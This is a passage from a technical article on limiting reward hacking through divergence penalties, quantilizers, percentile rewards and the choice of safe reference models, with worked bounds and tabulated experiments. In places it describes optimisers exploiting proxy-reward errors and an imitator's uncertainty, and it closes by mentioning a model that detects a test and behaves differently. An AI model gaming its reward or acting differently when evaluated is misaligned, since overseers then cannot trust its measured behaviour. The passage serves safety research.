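The last policy is by far the closest to the reference by KL divergence, but the furthest away by the other two measures. All three measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large ratios as a parameter called the order rises. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to a more reliable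 reward than KL did.

Let g be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference, and G its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The bound guarantees an improvement only if g is greater than √((1 − r²) χ²). For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a normally distributed proxy, g is about 2.7 and χ² is 99, so the correlation r must exceed 0.96. With q = 0.1, it must exceed 0.81. These are high correlations to require of a proxy chosen because the true reward was too hard to measure.

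The experiments covered five tasks. The χ² penalty compared how often the policy and the reference reach each situation and take each action there, while the usual KL penalty compared only their choice of action in each situation. Over many steps, these comparisons can give very different results. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because its reply can't affect which prompt it receives.

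| Task (true reward, higher is better) | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

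Every policy did worse than the reference without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty. The evidence for preferring χ² to KL is weaker than it appears from the table, because the two penalties also differ in what they apply to. On the chatbot task, where only the divergence differs, the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. On the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on situations. The results in the table also use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a real developer wouldn't know.

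Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make that last objection and call the worst-case guarantee weak. They derive the lowest true reward consistent with a given correlation,

G ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

and train the policy to maximise it. For r = 0.5, g = 1 and χ² = 4, the new bound is −1.0, compared with −1.5 under the old one. A little algebra shows that the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the newer one gives a better estimate of the worst case but doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements.

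Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method achieved, but they accept that nobody has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. Neither bound applies if the policy does something that the reference never does, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards for such behaviour. Some policies trained with the earlier method did this, partly because the program that estimated the divergence was undertrained. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs when they calculated worst-case rewards, so their figures don't cover cases where neither bound applies.

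### Percentiles inside training

A developer can also remove the heavy tail from the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces a reply's reward with its percentile among replies from the reference distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error in the original reward, however large, then can't raise the new reward above 1.

This turns out to bring back something close to the quantilizer's bound. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal solution makes a reply at percentile u more likely by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). Since percentiles under the reference are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest factor is

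(1/β) / (1 − exp(−1/β))

which is almost exactly 1/β when β is small. With β = 0.01, no reply becomes more than about 100 times as likely, and training favours only the top 5% of replies. With β = 0.001, it favours the top 1%.

Here a relative baseline limits harm because it shapes how training moves probability, rather than being used to judge a finished model. The limit applies to the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. Percentiles also discard information about size. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses more than moderate ones if its reward treated them alike.

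### Finding a safe reference and measuring its harm

How well the bounds limit harm depends on how safe the reference distribution is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, says that people would need to be able to sample from the reference many times without getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The natural substitute is a model trained to imitate people.

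Limiting divergence from a model that imitates trusted people is a weaker safeguard than limiting divergence from the people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that an imitator that is uncertain about what a trusted person would do gives some probability to strange actions, which an optimiser can exploit with only a small increase in KL divergence. The paper describes a more pessimistic imitator, whose rule is roughly "Don't do anything I might never do", but this imitator may rule out almost everything and have to keep asking a person for help.

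An evaluator also has to measure how often the reference causes harm. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 harmless draws in a row. The bound on the harm rate of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then be 0.01. Testing the quantilizer directly would establish the same limit with only about 300 harmless draws. The bound is therefore most useful where the reference already has a long record, or where testing the optimised system would itself be dangerous.

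Sampling from the reference is also a poor way to find the errors that optimisation will exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI judge that scores replies and that developers correct using a limited number of expert labels. In the paper's simplified setting, the judge overrates some rare bad replies, and each label corrects the judge's score for only the labelled reply. Suppose 100 such replies together make up 0.1% of the original model's output. The paper's theorem implies that after 71,000 labels on that model's replies, training would still very probably produce a model that gives bad replies at least 11% of the time.

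About 1,500 labels would very probably be enough if the experts labelled replies from a different distribution. This distribution resembles the output of a model already trained against the flawed judge, but gives extra weight to the rarer replies. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, reward hacking persisted with labels on the original model's replies but decreased with labels on replies from the new distribution.

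### Repeated choices

A quantilizer's bound covers a single choice. If a quantilizer makes many choices and each does separate harm, total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the reference total. This limit fails when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a coding agent introduces a security hole only if it makes three particular edits, each with an independent 1% chance under the reference. The chance of all three is one in a million. With q = 0.1 for each edit, each can become ten times as likely, so the combination can become 1,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

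The same multiplication occurs if a developer trains a model, makes it the new reference and trains again. Three rounds with q = 0.1 allow a factor of 1,000 relative to the first reference. For KL penalties, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that resetting the reference k times should lead to the same ideal solution as a single penalty k times weaker. In its experiments, proxy rewards were similar, but true reward was significantly higher with resets. The theory describes the result of training to completion, and the path training takes evidently affects the outcome too.

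### When the developer submits one chosen model

A developer chooses which model to submit for evaluation rather than drawing one at random. Carey points out that if the options form a continuum, each one has zero probability in the reference distribution, so a strategy that always picks a single option can do unlimited harm. This applies to a developer who picks the best model by any formula, even one that rewards similarity to the reference.

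A regulator could restore a bound by requiring the developer to train n models with a fixed method and release one of them. Expected harm would then be at most n times the method's average. But the regulator would have to confirm that the developer trained only n models, which is hard because nobody can repeat a training run exactly. The developer also chooses the method, whose average harm is unknown before release.

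Applying the bound to replies instead of models seems more promising. Let D be an older model with a long and acceptable record, and P the new one. If P is never more than 1/q times as likely as D to give a particular reply, its expected harm per reply is at most 1/q times D's on the same prompts. This holds however the developer chose P. An evaluator with access to both models can calculate the ratio of the two probabilities for any reply. If the ratio is at most 1/q for all n replies sampled from P, and harm per reply is at most 1, then replies with higher ratios add no more than about 3/n to the bound, with 95% confidence.

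The main obstacle is the length of outputs. A language model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability ratios for successive tokens multiply. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more likely under the new model, the whole reply is about 145 times as likely. Ordinary replies from a new generation of models would exceed any useful cap, so the method suits light fine-tuning better than a new model. It is also of little use for an agent that does harm through a long series of actions.

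The older model's record may not apply to the newer model either, because it reflects who used the older model and what they asked. A more capable model may attract different requests. The evaluator's prompts also have to match real use, and a model that detects a test could behave differently, which would distort the measured ratios.
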